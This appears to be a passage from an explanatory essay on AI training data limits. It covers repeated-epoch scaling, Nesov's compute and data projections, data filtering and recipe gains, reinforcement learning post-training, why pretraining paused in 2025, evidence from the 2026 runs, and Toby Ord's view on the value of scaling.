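The first term is the error from the model being too small, and the second is the error from overfitting the U unique examples. As the model size N grows, the first term shrinks and the second rises, so their sum is lowest at a size proportional to U^(δ/(α+γ)). A model larger than this does worse, even with unlimited compute. On 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was about 250,000 parameters.

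Bryant and Liu note that their fitted constants hold only for a particular training recipe. Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay for each model size and saw the loss keep falling as models grew. Baron and colleagues criticize Bryant and Liu, as well as Lovelace and colleagues, for keeping the training settings fixed across scales. The largest useful model therefore depends on the recipe as well as the text, and companies with years to prepare can improve the recipe.

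Repeating data can also let a developer filter it more strictly. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that training for up to ten epochs on strictly filtered text could beat training for one epoch on the collection it came from, which was ten times larger. Getting this result required adjusting the training recipe.

Nesov projects future training runs by splitting a data shortage equally between model size and epochs. The projection assumes 200 trillion unique tokens, and models that use one in eight of their experts until 2027 and about one in 30 from 2028.

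| Year | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Tokens wanted (trillion) | Shortage | Increase in model size | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 160 | none | none | under 1 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 350 | 1.75-fold | 1.3 times | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 900 | 4.5-fold | 2.1 times | 2.1 |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 1,800 | about 9-fold | 3 times | 2.9 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 3,000 | 15-fold | 4 times | 3.9 |

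Even the 2031 model would see its data only about four times, which is within the range that small experiments support. Nesov guesses that with unlimited data, more compute and greater sparsity would make the 2028 model's pretraining worth 30 times that of the 2026 model, but with the shortage, perhaps only 20 times.

The figure of 200 trillion tokens is the weak point, because Nesov supposes that only about half are text, and images and video have so far added almost nothing to models' language skills. With 100 trillion tokens of text, the largest models of 2026 would already be short of data by a factor of 1.6, and those of 2028 by a factor of nine. Making up for the ninefold shortage would take a model three times larger, trained for three epochs, which is still feasible in theory.

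### Better text

Developers can also try to get more from each token. Rewriting text has helped models remember facts, but small experiments suggest that it helps less with general prediction in large models. There is stronger evidence that choosing and cleaning text well helps.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. They trained small models with these combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better datasets made training 12 times as compute-efficient over the period, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

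By the square-root rule, a developer who needs only a twelfth of the compute also needs 3.5 times less text. But the gain came partly from filters that discard most text. Patel and Han trained their models on a tiny fraction of each dataset, so they had enough of the best pages, but a frontier run would run short.

Improvements to the whole training recipe may help more. Magic, a company working on AI programmers, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that one of its models matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute. A second model, trained with ten times as much compute as the first, outperformed every public base model on the company's tests. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, training with a fiftieth of the compute takes a seventh of the text, or about 5 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion.

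Magic compared the models by how well they predicted private code, research papers and solutions to math problems. The saving varied by subject, from 45-fold on papers to 127-fold on math, and could be smaller for ordinary prose. Even a tenfold saving would cut the text needed by a factor of 3.2, enough to offset about a year and a half of growth in demand at 2.2 times a year.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

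Reinforcement learning needs little new human text. It is part of post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Until about 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

New methods for training models to reason with reinforcement learning changed this balance. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI calculates that spending $2 million on the new post-training and $20 million on pretraining could produce a model as good as one that had cost $200 million to pretrain. Pretraining with a tenth of the compute requires about a third as much text, so the new methods reduced the demand for text for a while.

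That saving is hard to repeat. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase the compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1 percent of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total budget, and developers have to divide their chips between the two.

Reinforcement learning also has a data problem. Epoch AI lists a shortage of training environments as a possible limit, which agrees with DePue's warning about hard tasks. Developers can generate new tasks automatically in fields such as programming, but this is harder in fields where no program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning also depends on pretraining, because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from.

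This reply is good evidence that AI can keep improving without much new text. It is weaker evidence that pretraining itself can keep scaling.

### Bought data

Bought text is too expensive to extend pretraining much. At the rates estimated earlier, $100 billion would pay experts to write about 2.5 trillion tokens. Adding those to a corpus of 50 trillion would support a run only 10 percent larger. More generally, Bryant and Liu's equation implies that as data becomes more expensive relative to compute, a developer should buy less of it and train for more epochs.

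However, expert material can greatly improve a particular skill. DePue credits targeted data collection for much of OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity. The companies also designed reinforcement learning tasks for these fields, so it is unclear how much the added pretraining text contributed. Either way, buying data will probably make progress in selected fields more expensive without improving nearly everything at once, the way more web text used to.

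### Why pretraining paused in 2025

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, looked like early support for Sutskever's view. It used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

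GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as its additional compute would predict, according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. The prediction was based on the link between compute and benchmark scores in eight Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months. But GPT-4.5 came out two years after GPT-4, so better data and methods may have supplied part of the improvement.

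GPT-5 followed in August 2025, and Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch attributes this mainly to better returns from post-training and to pressure from competitors, which left no time to apply the new methods to a larger model. It listed a shortage of pretraining text as a possible obstacle to later growth, but not as a main reason for the drop in compute.

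Chips were also scarce. Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used about half of them for three months. The company needed the rest to serve users and run experiments.

Nesov adds that the servers available then could not run very large models quickly. A compute-optimal model for the biggest 2024 budgets would have had about 4.2 trillion total parameters, but those servers became slow above about 1.3 trillion. Newer servers removed this limit for 2026 models.

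These explanations all rest on outside estimates, but they are consistent with one another and explain the timing better than a shortage of text does. If the effective stock is near 300 trillion tokens, GPT-4.5 was far too small to exhaust it.

### What the 2026 runs show

Pretraining runs appear to have started growing again. Nesov estimates that one run, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A comment on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* explains that about 200,000 H100 chips, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, could perform that many operations in three months at 40 percent of full speed. If the estimate is right, it contradicts Josh You's prediction that there would be no new run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

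The calculation shows what a company's chips could have done, not what they did. It also assumes 8-bit arithmetic. With 16-bit arithmetic, the same chips would complete about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only slightly more than was used to train Grok 4.

Reports about OpenAI suggest the same. In a July 2026 memo, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining problems and was working on a much larger model called Doug, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*). SemiAnalysis also believes that OpenAI's models from o1 to GPT-5 were all built on a base model from the time of GPT-4o. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

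Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on compute is also rising, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Those totals include serving customers and running experiments, so they show that the companies can afford larger training runs but not that they have carried them out.

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which published a chart of its base models' log-perplexity, or average loss per token, on code it had kept out of training. The chart covers models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, as well as an unreleased internal model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed it as rare evidence from a closed developer that pretraining is still improving.

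The chart largely separates the effect of pretraining from that of reinforcement learning, because base models have not been through the later stages of training. But it does not separate the effect of more compute from that of better data or methods. Magic's fiftyfold saving shows that a developer can lower the loss a great deal without a larger run. Code is also a favorable case, since developers can generate more of it and check it by running it. The chart is therefore strong evidence that pretraining did not stop improving in 2024, but it provides little evidence about whether fresh prose is running short.

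The products are even harder to interpret, because between GPT-4 and the models of 2026 developers changed the size of the pretraining run, the data, the reinforcement learning and the amount of thinking a model does before it answers. Nobody can attribute a gain on a mathematics or programming test to pretraining alone. A larger run also doesn't guarantee a better product. Transformer notes that Grok 4 used a record amount of compute, but testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

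### Whether scaling is worth its price

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, thinks much of the disagreement comes from mixing up three questions. The first is whether the scaling laws still hold, so that more compute and data lower the loss as predicted. The second is how fast developers are increasing pretraining compute, and the third is how much practical benefit each tenfold increase brings.

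Ord accepts that the scaling laws may hold, but he thinks the yearly increase in pretraining compute for leading models has dropped from more than tenfold to less than threefold, and that each tenfold increase has become less useful. He suggests that developers may have already used all the books and have only less valuable text, such as Reddit comments, left to add. He estimates that pretraining now contributes about half as much to AI progress as it did before GPT-4.

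Epoch AI's figure of fivefold annual growth describes the runs with the most compute, while Ord is describing the best models, so both can be true. Epoch AI also found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The 2026 estimates weaken this part of Ord's case. If they are right, a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 60 times the size of GPT-4's, produced one of the best models of the year.

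His point about value is harder to test. The scaling laws predict diminishing returns, because each tenfold increase in compute removes a similar fraction of the remaining loss, which keeps shrinking. Whether an improvement is worth paying for depends on what it lets a model do. A small drop in loss may be worth billions of dollars if it makes an AI agent reliable enough to finish a job, but very little if customers can't tell the difference. A shortage of text makes each improvement more expensive, so companies could stop scaling before they reach any technical limit.
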